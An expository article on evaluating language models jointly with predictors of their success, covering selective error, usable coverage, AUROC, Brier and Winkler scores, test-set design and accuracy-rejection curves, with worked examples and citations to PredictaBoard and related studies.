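# Scoring an AI model jointly with its success predictor

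## What it means to score a model and its success predictor together

A success predictor estimates the probability that a particular AI model will answer a given question correctly. Someone running the model can use these estimates to send risky questions to a person or another system and let the model answer the rest. How well this works depends on how often the model is right and how well the predictor distinguishes questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong. Some researchers therefore score the model and predictor as a pair, by how many questions the pair can answer while keeping the error rate under a limit the user has chosen.

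*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for pairs of this kind in which the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its opening illustration compares two systems. System A answers 66% of the questions correctly, and its success predictor has a Brier score of 0.132. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the results, so lower is better. System B answers 50% correctly, but its predictor has a Brier score of 0.029. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts A ahead by 16 points, but a user who can tolerate an error rate of 1%, 5% or 10% gets more questions answered with B.

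If they answer every question, A fails on 34% and B on half, so the user can reach those error rates only by rejecting questions. B's predictor gives a low probability of success to most of the questions B fails, so the user can reject them while losing few successes. More of A's failures are on questions that its predictor rates as likely successes, so the user has to reject many successes to remove them.

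### Cut-off, coverage and selective error

A question here is any test item whose answer can be marked right or wrong. In the formulas below, y = 1 if the model answers the question correctly (a success) and y = 0 if it doesn't (a failure). The success predictor (an "assessor" in *PredictaBoard*) estimates the probability p that the model will succeed on each question. The user picks a cut-off, rejects every question whose p is below it, and passes the rest to the model.

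Coverage is the share of all questions that the user accepts. Selective error, which many papers call selective risk, is the model's error rate on the accepted questions only. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave general definitions of both. They treat a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f is the classifier and g is a selection function, equal to 1 for an input that the pair accepts and 0 for one that it rejects. Write ℓ(x) for the loss on input x, which is 1 if f gets x wrong and 0 if f gets it right, and E for the average over all inputs. Then:

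coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(x) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

On a finite test set, coverage is the fraction of questions accepted, and selective error is the fraction of accepted questions answered incorrectly. A pair can reach a very low selective error by rejecting nearly every question, so selective error means little without the corresponding coverage.

Ten invented questions are enough to see the definitions at work. The table lists them from the highest predicted probability to the lowest.

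| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability p | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model's answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

The model answers six of the ten questions correctly, so its accuracy is 0.6 and its error rate without any rejection is 40%. With a cut-off of 0.5, the user accepts questions 1 to 6 and the model gets one of them wrong, so coverage is 0.6 and selective error is 1/6, about 17%. With a cut-off of 0.82, the user accepts only the first three questions and the model gets all of them right, so coverage is 0.3 and selective error is 0.

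The error tolerance is the highest selective error that the user will accept, and usable coverage is the largest coverage at which the selective error stays within it. In the example, usable coverage is 0.6 at a tolerance of 20%. It falls to 0.3 at a tolerance of 10%, because every larger set includes the confident mistake on question 4, which keeps the selective error above 10%. *PredictaBoard* calls usable coverage the "Predictably Valid Region", or PVR, and *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) calls it coverage at a selective accuracy constraint, or SAC.

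### What accuracy leaves out

A model's accuracy doesn't depend on whether anyone could have predicted its failures. If the predictor for the model in the table were replaced with one that outputs 0.6 for every question, the user could accept either all ten questions, with an error rate of 40%, or none of them. Usable coverage at a tolerance of 10% would fall from 0.3 to 0. If the predictor instead ranked every success above every failure, the user could accept six questions with no errors. Accepting a seventh would raise the error rate to one in seven, or 14%, which is above the tolerance. So with an accuracy of 0.6 on these ten questions, usable coverage can be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, depending on the predictor.

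Galil and colleagues give a starker example, with two models that forecast whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.95 to every forecast, including the wrong ones. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 on each correct forecast and 0.4 on each wrong one. The confidence score serves as the success predictor. An investor with model B can ignore every forecast at 0.4 and act on the rest, which are all correct. An investor with model A can't tell which forecasts are wrong, so acting on any of them carries a 5% risk of error.

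The choice between A and B depends on the error rate the investor will tolerate, so accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores aren't enough to settle it. If the investor requires an error rate below 5%, A's coverage is 0 and B's is 0.4. If the investor accepts 5%, A's coverage rises to 1 and B's stays at 0.4.

### Scores for the predictor alone

Ranking pairs only by the quality of their predictors ignores how useful the models are. *PredictaBoard* gives the example of a language model that fails on every question. The model is useless, but a predictor that always outputs 0 predicts its failures perfectly. A model that always succeeds is just as predictable, with a predictor that always outputs 1. Both predictors have a Brier score of 0, the best possible. Usable coverage separates the two pairs, because it is 0 for the model that always fails (at any tolerance below 100%) and 1 for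 the model that always succeeds.

Real models are rarely that extreme, and a model's accuracy distorts some of the usual measures of a predictor more than others. Three of these measures matter for what follows.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, meaning how well the predictor orders the questions. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher p than a randomly chosen failure, where a tie counts as half:

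AUROC = P(p of a success > p of a failure) + ½ · P(the two are equal)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The table has six successes and four failures, which makes 24 success–failure pairs. The failure has the higher p in four of these pairs: question 4 ranks above the successes on questions 5, 6 and 8, and question 7 ranks above the success on question 8. The AUROC is therefore 20/24, or 0.83. It depends only on the order of the p values, so halving every p would leave it unchanged. AUROC is undefined for a model that always fails, because there are no successes to compare.

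A predictor that outputs one constant has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy, so AUROC is easier to compare across models than the Brier score. But AUROC doesn't measure how often the model succeeds. A model that answers 1% of questions correctly can have an AUROC of 1 if its predictor ranks those questions above all the others, and the user still gets correct answers to only about 1% of the questions.

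AUROC can rise as the model gets worse, as Ding and colleagues pointed out in 2019. They made a classifier's least confident correct answers wrong and left its confidence scores unchanged. If we do the same to questions 8, 6 and 5 in the table, every success has a higher confidence score than every failure. AUROC then rises from 0.83 to 1, while accuracy and usable coverage at a tolerance of 20% both drop from 0.6 to 0.3.

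Galil and colleagues defend AUROC against this objection. First, they think the effect is unlikely to appear outside artificial models, because a real model's confidence would probably change when its answer changed. Second, they argue that the altered model is better at uncertainty estimation, since its user can tell exactly when it is right. The first argument seems sound. The second is correct about how confidence ranks the answers, but it gives no reason to prefer the altered model, because the user of the original could set the same cut-off, accept the same three questions and get the same three correct answers.

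**The Brier score**, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, looks at the probabilities themselves. Over n questions it is:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ (p − y)²

For the table, it is 0.16. Unlike AUROC, it also depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed success rates. For example, the predictor is calibrated at p = 0.7 if the model succeeds on 70% of the questions assigned that probability.

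The trouble comes when one compares Brier scores across models. Suppose a model succeeds on a share q of the questions, its base rate, and a lazy predictor outputs q every time. The successes, a share q of the total, each contribute (1 − q)², and the failures, a share 1 − q, each contribute q². The score is then:

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q) · [(1 − q) + q] = q(1 − q)

A predictor that always gives the model's accuracy q as its probability of success has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.0475 at either q = 0.95 or q = 0.05. A score of 0.0475 looks excellent, even though this predictor has no information about individual questions. A predictor with a Brier score of 0.05 on a model with 50% accuracy looks slightly worse, although its score is 80% below the 0.25 that the base rate alone would give.

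The same calculation applies to the two systems in the opening illustration. For system A, the base rate gives a score of 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224, and its predictor's 0.132 is 41% lower. For system B, the base rate gives 0.25, and its predictor's 0.029 is 88% lower. B's predictor is better on both the raw score and the reduction from the baseline, and accounting for B's higher baseline widens the gap.

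**Winkler's score** builds this correction in. The decision theorist Robert Winkler proposed in 1994 to measure a forecast against the base rate and then rescale the difference. Applied to the squared error, the score for one question is:

W = [(q − y)² − (p − y)²] / T, where T = (1 − q)² if p ≥ q, and T = q² if p < q

The numerator is the improvement over the base rate on that question. The denominator is the most that a forecast on the same side of q could have gained by being certain and correct. Averaged over the questions, the score is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that always outputs q, and it goes negative for a predictor that does worse than the base rate. The table's predictor gets 0.30. The model that always fails, with its predictor at 0, now gets 0 where the Brier score gave it full marks. (For a model that never fails the formula comes out as 0/0, so one has to fix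 a convention.)

Galil's two stock models show how far the measures can disagree about the same pairs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.16 |
| Winkler's score | 0 | 0.22 |
| Usable coverage, tolerance just under 5% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Usable coverage, tolerance 5% | 1 | 0.4 |

The Brier and Winkler rows follow from the formulas above, which use only whether the forecast was right. Galil and colleagues compute the Brier score over all three possible movements of the stock and get 0.096 for A and 0.54 for B, which ranks the models in the same order. Model B does worse on this measure partly because it is poorly calibrated, with a confidence of only 0.6 on forecasts that are always right. This doesn't hurt the investor here, because any cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6 still separates the right forecasts from the wrong ones.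 It would matter if the investor had to act on every forecast and weigh each by its probability. For tasks where the model cannot abstain, Galil and colleagues recommend calibration measures or the Brier score.

Winkler's score agrees with AUROC on these two models, and of the three measures it is least affected by differences in the base rate. But it scores only the predictor. A perfect predictor gets 1 whether its model is right on 1% of the questions or on 99%, so the user still has to combine the score with accuracy. Usable coverage reflects both, since it counts the questions that the user can hand over to the model.

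### Where the idea comes from

The reject option is nearly as old as machine recognition of print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied characters corrupted by poor printing or device noise, and one of his criteria was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. His rule rejects a character when the probability of its likeliest reading falls below a threshold. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between the two rates under the optimum rule. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, plotted accuracy against rejection to compare classifiers on gene-expression data, arguing that in healthcare it is safer to leave a doubtful sample unclassified. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) developed a theory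 of the risk-coverage trade-off, but only for noise-free problems, in which some perfect classifier exists, so their guarantees do not carry over to language models, although their definitions do. A general solution to the problem of maximising coverage under a limit on selective risk took longer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits Pietraszek (2005) and El-Yaniv and Wiener with solving special cases only. Most of this work took the confidence score from the classifier itself. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, proposed instead to train a separate "assessor model" on a system's test results to estimate how the system will do on a new problem, and to supply one with every deployed AI system. All three also co-wrote *PredictaBoard*, which pairs such assessors with large language models and scores each pair by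 the questions it can accept at a given error tolerance.

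## Deciding what the predictor may see and which questions to test on

Two people can score the same model on the same benchmark and get different usable coverage because one gave the predictor more information, counted success differently, or used the test questions to choose the cut-off. The tester has to settle these choices before scoring any model and predictor, since each one changes what the score means.

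### What the predictor may see

At minimum, a predictor sees the text of the question. PredictaBoard's own predictors are classifiers that use only this text. Even crude predictors of this kind do better than chance. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the number of words in a mathematics problem predicts success on it. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, word count gave an AUROC of 0.62 at the lowest reasoning setting. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.68.

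A model can also forecast its own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench. In the prompt, they told the model not to solve the problem, asked about a single attempt, and warned that a later failure would be very costly. Separately, they had the same model write the code and recorded whether it succeeded.

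Every model was overconfident: its average forecast was higher than the share of tasks it solved. Most models still gave higher probabilities to the tasks they solved than to the tasks they failed, so their AUROC was above 0.5. Newer and larger models generally did no better, although within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and seemed to have higher AUROC. As in the stock example, poor calibration alone does not reduce usable coverage, but it hurts a user who takes the forecasts at face value and accepts everything above 0.95, expecting a 5% error rate.

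Models that reason before replying are harder to test this way, because a model asked for a forecast could solve the whole coding task in its hidden reasoning and then report its confidence in that solution. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero. The forecasts then come before the solution, but the results apply only to these models with reasoning switched off, which the researchers list as a significant limitation.

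The predictor may also see how the model did on earlier questions. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure, and let it see the earlier outcomes. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. AUROC improved slightly for most models but fell for some of the smaller ones, and all the models kept predicting success rates above 50%.

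*RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) instead gave each model a "report card" with its most common grade on each of several datasets. Small models had often predicted their grades no better than a random guess without the card, and they improved a great deal with it. But a model can get this improvement by recognising which dataset a question comes from and repeating the grade on the card, which doesn't help it predict which questions within a dataset it will get right.

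Anyone with access to the model's weights can predict success from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the question. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to give a prediction. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions for three families of open models. The probes predicted success on other knowledge datasets better than predictors without access to the activations, and better than the models' own stated forecasts. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained theirs on mathematics and coding problems, using the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated anything.

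A predictor that sees the finished answer estimates something else. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two quantities as conditional probabilities. In the notation used here, they are:

before answering: P(y = 1 | question)

after answering: P(y = 1 | question, reasoning, answer)

A success predictor can estimate the chance that the model will solve a question, taken over all the answers it might give, or the chance that one particular answer is right. Estimating the second means checking an answer rather than forecasting whether the model will succeed.

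Some predictors see only part of the model's attempt. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) monitors an AI agent during a long task and stops the run once the outcome looks clear. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues to fix, it could stop about 35% of runs early and predict their outcomes with 95% accuracy.

| What the predictor sees | What has to run before the decision | What the user needs |
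|---|---|---|
| Question text | The predictor only | The model's past results, for training |
| The model's stated forecast | A short reply from the model | The ability to prompt the model |
| Activations on the question | One pass of the question through the model | The model's weights and past results |
| Part of a run | The model's work up to that point | A log of the run |
| Finished answer | The whole answer | The answer |

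### What barring the answer gains and costs

*PredictaBoard* allows activations on the question but bars the model's outputs, for three reasons.

One reason to bar the predictor from seeing the model's outputs is that it might come to depend implicitly on the correct answer, which nobody has when the model is in use. For example, when a benchmark publishes reference solutions, some of EarlyEval's inputs measure how much the files and tests the agent has touched overlap with those in the reference solution. This is reasonable for Shi and colleagues, who want to make benchmarks cheaper to run, but a user with a new problem has no reference solution. But barring outputs wouldn't remove the risk, because EarlyEval's inputs also include the size of the reference solution, which a predictor could use before the agent had done anything. Barring anything derived from the answer key would be more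 direct.

The second reason is manipulation, since a model can write a wrong answer that looks convincing. *PredictaBoard* compares this with how training on human feedback makes outputs more persuasive. A predictor that sees only the question text can't be misled by the answer. Activations give less protection because they come from the model, and further training could in principle change them in ways that mislead a probe.

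The third reason, wasted computation, is the easiest to measure. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose a model for each problem in the mathematics benchmark MATH. The options were two smaller models and GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning settings. One setting of the probe method cost $12.56 and got 92.1% of the problems right. Choosing instead by generating five answers from every option and measuring how well they agreed cost $77.88 and got 92.4% right. Sending every problem to GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting cost $40.00 and got 92.0% right.

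If the predictor may not see outputs, the user loses evidence about the particular answer. *PIE* (2025), which predicts the quality of finished outputs, notes that forecasting before the output exists is harder. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained a small network to predict correctness from a model's internal states while it writes its answer. The network reached an AUROC of 0.896 across five mathematics benchmarks, but a ban on outputs rules out such a predictor. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that models state before and after answering. Confidence stated afterward was better in nearly all settings, though usually by a modest amount, and the gains were largest in mathematics.

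Seeing its own work doesn't always help a model judge it. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast of their success after every step of 499 SWE-bench tasks. Only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their solution than after the first step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

Barring the predictor from seeing the model's outputs makes sense when answers take a lot of compute to generate, or when the aim is to learn which questions a model can handle. If answers take little compute and the user only wants to catch the bad ones, a checker that sees them will probably give more usable coverage. *PredictaBoard* leaves room for a later version that scores checkers. A ranking that mixed checkers with forecasters would favour the checkers without showing how much more compute they need.

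### One run or many

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. The tester has to decide which of these results y stands for. Lugoloobi and colleagues use four definitions:

- Greedy: the model always picks the likeliest next word, which gives one fixed answer to mark.
- Majority of K: the model answers K times, and the most frequent answer counts.
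- Pass at K: the question counts as solved if at least one of K answers is right.
- Success rate: the share of K answers that are right, a number between 0 and 1.

An invented test shows how much this matters. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a 90% chance of getting each of 50 easier ones right and a 50% chance on each of 50 harder ones, and the predictor knows these chances exactly. The table gives the expected results, assuming that the runs are independent and that all wrong answers to a question are the same.

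| What counts as success | Success on the easier 50 | Success on the harder 50 | Usable coverage at 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run is right | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Majority of five runs is right | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| At least one of five runs is right | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1 |

The model, the questions and the quality of the predictor are the same in every row. The last row is useful only to someone who can pick out the right answer among five, for example by running tests on code. For anyone else, it greatly overstates what the model can do.

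The first row also shows the limit on any forecast made before the answer. The predictor is as good as it can be, but its AUROC on single runs is only 0.74, and the user can't get the error rate below 10%, because no one can tell from the question which runs will go wrong. A perfect checker of the finished answers could accept the 70 correct ones with no errors. So a low AUROC may mean that the model is erratic, which better training of the predictor would not fix.

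Finlay and colleagues apply this distinction by training a model to give one confidence estimate before reasoning and another after answering. The first is trained to match the model's success rate over many runs of the same question, and the second to match whether its one answer was right. On one mathematics benchmark, this reduced the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best method that uses only one confidence estimate.

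A measured success rate is an estimate. If the true rate is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.22 with five runs and 0.07 with fifty. Lugoloobi and colleagues used five runs for GPT-OSS-20B, which takes a lot of compute to run, and fifty for the smaller models. Their probes predicted success rates less well for GPT-OSS-20B, with a rank correlation between predicted and observed rates of 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 0.40 at high, compared with 0.64 for two small mathematics models. Some of that gap may come from the noisier labels that five runs produce.

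Lugoloobi and colleagues counted GPT-OSS-20B as successful on a problem if the majority of five runs gave the right answer. From low to high reasoning, the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probes' AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. They conclude that more reasoning makes success harder to predict in advance. But the AUROC figures weight three datasets equally, although MATH has 5,000 test problems, the school-level set GSM8K has 1,319 and the competition set AIME 2025 has 30.

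| Test set | AUROC, low reasoning | AUROC, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.375 |

At high reasoning the model solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC of 0.375 depends on how the probe ranked two failures. AUROC did not fall on MATH. It did fall from 0.793 to 0.691 on 2,975 problems from a school competition, so the effect seems real there, but the fall from 0.78 to 0.64 exaggerates it. The same 30 AIME problems account for most of another reported result, that one small model's greedy answers are easier to predict than its majority answers (0.84 against 0.76). On MATH the two figures are 0.837 and 0.838.

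Success also depends on who marks the answer. Ashley and colleagues had a language model grade each answer as "great", "ok" or "bad". They found that its grades differed less between models when it marked each answer alone than when it marked all the models' answers together. A tester who uses a marker like this has to say which grades count as success and how the grading was done.

### Which questions go into which set

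Scoring a pair takes three separate sets of questions: one to train the predictor, one to choose its settings and cut-off, and one to test the pair. *PredictaBoard* fixes its training, validation and test sets in advance, so every pair uses the same split.

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on every layer of the network and several positions in the prompt, with eight strengths of regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting). They kept the probe that did best on validation questions and ran it once on the test questions. Validation and test results were usually close. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning, the AUROC on MATH was 0.840 in validation and 0.850 in the test. But on GSM8K, the same model's probe dropped from 0.921 to 0.629, so reporting only the validation figure would have made a mediocre predictor look excellent.

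Choosing the cut-off on the test questions has the same effect. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its predictor outputs random numbers. The chance that the ten highest-ranked questions all have right answers is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%. On a test of 100 questions, about one such predictor in nine would therefore show a usable coverage of at least 0.1 with no errors. The Predictably Valid Region in *PredictaBoard* comes from the curve on the test questions, so it shows what the best cut-off would have achieved in hindsight. A cut-off set beforehand may achieve less.

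All pairs should answer the same test questions, because usable coverage depends heavily on how hard the questions are. At low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B gets 86.6% of MATH right and 40% of AIME 2025. The questions should also be ones the models didn't see in training, and these two requirements can conflict. On a coding benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues split the questions by each model's release date, which guards against contamination but can leave different models with different tests. Using only questions newer than the newest model would satisfy both requirements, but the test would be smaller.

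Methods can also end up being tested on different questions when some forecasts are missing. Ni and colleagues compute their confidence measures only on responses with a valid confidence score, so a method that sometimes fails to give one is scored on fewer responses. When measuring usable coverage, it is safer to keep such questions in the test and count them as rejected.

The test questions may also be of a different kind from the training questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe on MATH for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The probe's AUROC was 0.739 on MATH but 0.515, close to chance, on GSM8K, which also consists of mathematics problems. The tester should report whether the test questions come from the same source as the training questions, and ideally give results for both cases. The tester should also put all runs of a question in the same set, either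 training or test, because otherwise the predictor can memorize how hard that question was.

For each question, the tester should keep the predicted probability, whether the model succeeded (or how many times out of K), and which set the question was in. Other people can then work out usable coverage at a different tolerance, compare two model-predictor pairs on the same questions, or leave out a dataset that is too small. Repeated runs don't replace questions. Ni and colleagues sample ten responses per question on their small competition sets, so a 30-problem set yields 300 responses but still covers only 30 problems.

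### The predictor's cost

A predictor that needs more compute than the model may not be worth using, however good it is. The comparison should include everything that has to run before the user can accept or reject a question. Ni and colleagues' network takes 0.199 milliseconds per response, while the model takes an average of 0.372 seconds to generate one. The network adds almost no time, but when it works from the finished response, it can't save the generation time. Probes on the question need only one pass of the prompt through the model.

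Training the predictor also takes compute, because it needs examples of the model succeeding and failing. The MATH training set has 6,000 problems, so running each one five times means generating 30,000 answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues also need a separate probe for every model. *PredictaBoard* does not yet count the compute a pair uses, but it suggests that a future competition could limit how much more the predictor may use than the model.

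To make a usable-coverage score comparable with others, a report must state:

- what the predictor saw, and whether any of it came from the answer key;
- the model's settings, including its reasoning budget;
- what counted as success, who marked it and how many runs it took;
- which questions trained the predictor, which set the cut-off and which tested the pair, with the number of questions in each set;
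- whether the test questions came from the same source as the training questions;
- how it treated questions without a forecast;
- what the predictor cost per question, next to the cost of the model's answer;
- where readers can find the results for each question.

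## Building the accuracy-rejection curve and reading off usable coverage

After the test, every question has a predicted probability of success p and a result y. To score the model and its predictor together, the tester ranks the questions by p and accepts them one at a time, starting with the highest. After each one, the tester records the share of the test accepted so far and the model's error rate on those questions. These points make up the accuracy-rejection curve.

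### From two columns to a curve

On a finite test, the averages that define coverage and selective error become sums over the questions. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, write them out for a given cut-off, c. Let 1[p ≥ c] equal 1 if a question's p is at least c and 0 otherwise, and let Σ add over all n test questions:

coverage(c) = (1/n) · Σ 1[p ≥ c]

selective error(c) = Σ (1 − y) · 1[p ≥ c] / Σ 1[p ≥ c]

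Both values change only when c passes one of the p values in the test, so the tester doesn't have to try every cut-off between 0 and 1. The procedure is:

1. Sort the questions from the highest p to the lowest.
2. For each k from 1 to n, accept the first k questions and count the failures among them, F.
3. Record the coverage, k/n, and the selective error, F/k.
4. Delete any row where the next question has the same p, because no cut-off can accept one of the two and reject the other.
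5. Plot the remaining rows.
6. For an error tolerance t, find the largest remaining k/n with F/k ≤ t. This is the usable coverage. If no row qualifies, it is 0.

If the tester recorded a success rate over several runs for each question instead of one result, F is the sum of 1 − y over the accepted questions and may not be a whole number.

This invented example compares two model-predictor pairs on a ten-question test. Pair 1's model answers seven questions correctly and Pair 2's answers five. Each predictor puts the questions in its own order, so the fourth row may be a different question for each pair.

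| Accepted (k) | Coverage | Pair 1: p | Result | Selective error | Pair 2: p | Result | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.95 | right | 0% | 0.95 | right | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.92 | right | 0% | 0.93 | right | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 0.90 | right | 0% | 0.91 | right | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 0.85 | wrong | 25% | 0.88 | right | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.80 | right | 20% | 0.85 | right | 0% |
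| 6 | 60% | 0.75 | right | 16.7% | 0.30 | wrong | 16.7% |
| 7 | 70% | 0.70 | right | 14.3% | 0.25 | wrong | 28.6% |
| 8 | 80% | 0.65 | right | 12.5% | 0.20 | wrong | 37.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.40 | wrong | 22.2% | 0.15 | wrong | 44.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.30 | wrong | 30% | 0.10 | wrong | 50% |

A risk-coverage curve plots selective error against coverage. An accuracy-rejection curve shows the same points as accuracy on accepted questions, 1 − F/k, against the rejection rate, 1 − k/n. Nadeem and colleagues start each curve at the model's plain accuracy, with nothing rejected, and end it at 100% accuracy, with everything rejected. The end point is a convention, since accuracy is undefined for a pair that answers nothing.

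Pair 2's curve starts at 50% accuracy and rises with each rejection until it reaches 100% at a rejection rate of 50%. Pair 1's starts at 70% and reaches 87.5% at a rejection rate of 20%. It then falls to 75% at a rejection rate of 60%, because the user rejects right answers while keeping the mistake on question 4. The next rejection removes that mistake and raises accuracy to 100%. The curves meet at a rejection rate of 40%, where both pairs are right on five of six questions.

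### Reading the curve at a fixed error tolerance

A user who has a limit on errors and can send rejected questions elsewhere needs to know the usable coverage. The user can read it off the plot by drawing a horizontal line at the required accuracy and finding the lowest rejection rate at which the curve is on or above that line.

At a tolerance of 10%, usable coverage is 30% for Pair 1 and 50% for Pair 2. At 20%, it is 80% for Pair 1 and 60% for Pair 2. Pair 2's model has only five right answers, and the user has already accepted them all at the lower tolerance, so a looser limit only adds wrong answers. Pair 1 has four right answers ranked below its first mistake, and the looser limit lets the user reach them. Pair 2 is ahead at every tolerance below 12.5%, and Pair 1 is ahead from there up to 50%, where both have full coverage. Whether the weaker model wins in general depends on both models'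 accuracy and on how well their predictors rank the questions.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, used this kind of score to evaluate a language model that answers questions about a passage. Half the test questions came from the dataset the model was trained on and half from a different one. They compared the model's own probability for its answer with a separate classifier trained to predict whether the answer was right. They also calculated the best score that any ordering of the same answers could achieve.

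| | Coverage at 20% tolerance | Coverage at 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Trained classifier | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Tightening the tolerance from 20% to 10% lowers the perfect ordering's coverage by about 8 points but nearly halves the trained classifier's. The model and its answers are the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from how well each method ranks the answers. Coverage at a strict tolerance is therefore more informative about the predictor than coverage at a loose one.

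### Reading it at a fixed coverage

Sometimes the user's constraint is review capacity. If a laboratory's staff can re-examine only 20% of its slides, the model has to handle the other 80%, and the laboratory wants to know how many of those the model will get wrong. The relevant score is selective error at a fixed coverage, read along a vertical line at that coverage on the plot. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) evaluates a classifier of cervical cell images this way, keeping the most confident predictions up to a chosen share and deferring the rest.

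At 80% coverage, the selective error is 12.5% for Pair 1 and 37.5% for Pair 2. At 60%, the two pairs have the same error, and at 50%, the error is 20% for Pair 1 and 0% for Pair 2. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies when language models should abstain on scientific questions, reports the error at 80% and 90% coverage.

This reading also works well for comparing two predictors on one model. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) did this with a network that labels photographs from ImageNet, a large image benchmark. When they accepted the 60% of images with the highest softmax response, the probability the network gives to its chosen label, the error was 10%. When they instead ranked the images by how much the output varied as parts of the network were randomly switched off, the error at the same coverage was over 20%.

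When a coverage level doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions, the number accepted has to be rounded. *ShiftGuard* (2026) rounds up and *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) rounds down. At 75% coverage of ten questions, rounding up accepts eight and gives Pair 2 an error of 37.5%, while rounding down accepts seven and gives 28.6%. On a test of several thousand questions, the difference is negligible.

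A more serious problem is that the tester fixes coverage by ranking all the test questions at once. A user who receives questions one at a time has to choose a cut-off in advance, and the share of new questions that score above it may differ from the target. *SelectiveNet* (2019) reports this gap on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With a target coverage of 75%, selection by softmax response accepted 64% of the test images, and a network trained to choose its own rejections accepted 80%.

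### Reading it at a fixed cut-off

The remaining score is accuracy on the accepted questions at a cut-off chosen in advance. Someone needs it when the cut-off is already fixed, for example by software or a company rule that lets the model answer only if p is at least 0.8. Under that rule, the user accepts five questions from each pair, of which Pair 1 gets 80% right and Pair 2 gets 100%.

Both pairs happen to accept five questions. With a cut-off of 0.7, the user accepts seven questions from Pair 1 at 85.7% accuracy and still five from Pair 2 at 100%. Neither result is clearly better, so the comparison has to include coverage as well as accuracy.

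A user who tolerates 20% error can usually set the cut-off below 0.8 and gain coverage. If the predictor is calibrated, questions scored exactly 0.8 have an 80% chance of success and those scored higher have a better chance, so a cut-off of 0.8 gives an average error below 20% on the accepted questions. For Pair 1, lowering the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.65 raises coverage from 50% to 80% and reduces the selective error from 20% to 12.5%.

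### When the error goes up and down

That last result is odd, since accepting more questions reduced the error. In Chow's 1970 theory, the error rate falls steadily as the user rejects more questions, but the theory assumes that the probabilities are exactly right. Real predictors make ranking mistakes, which make the curve go up and down.

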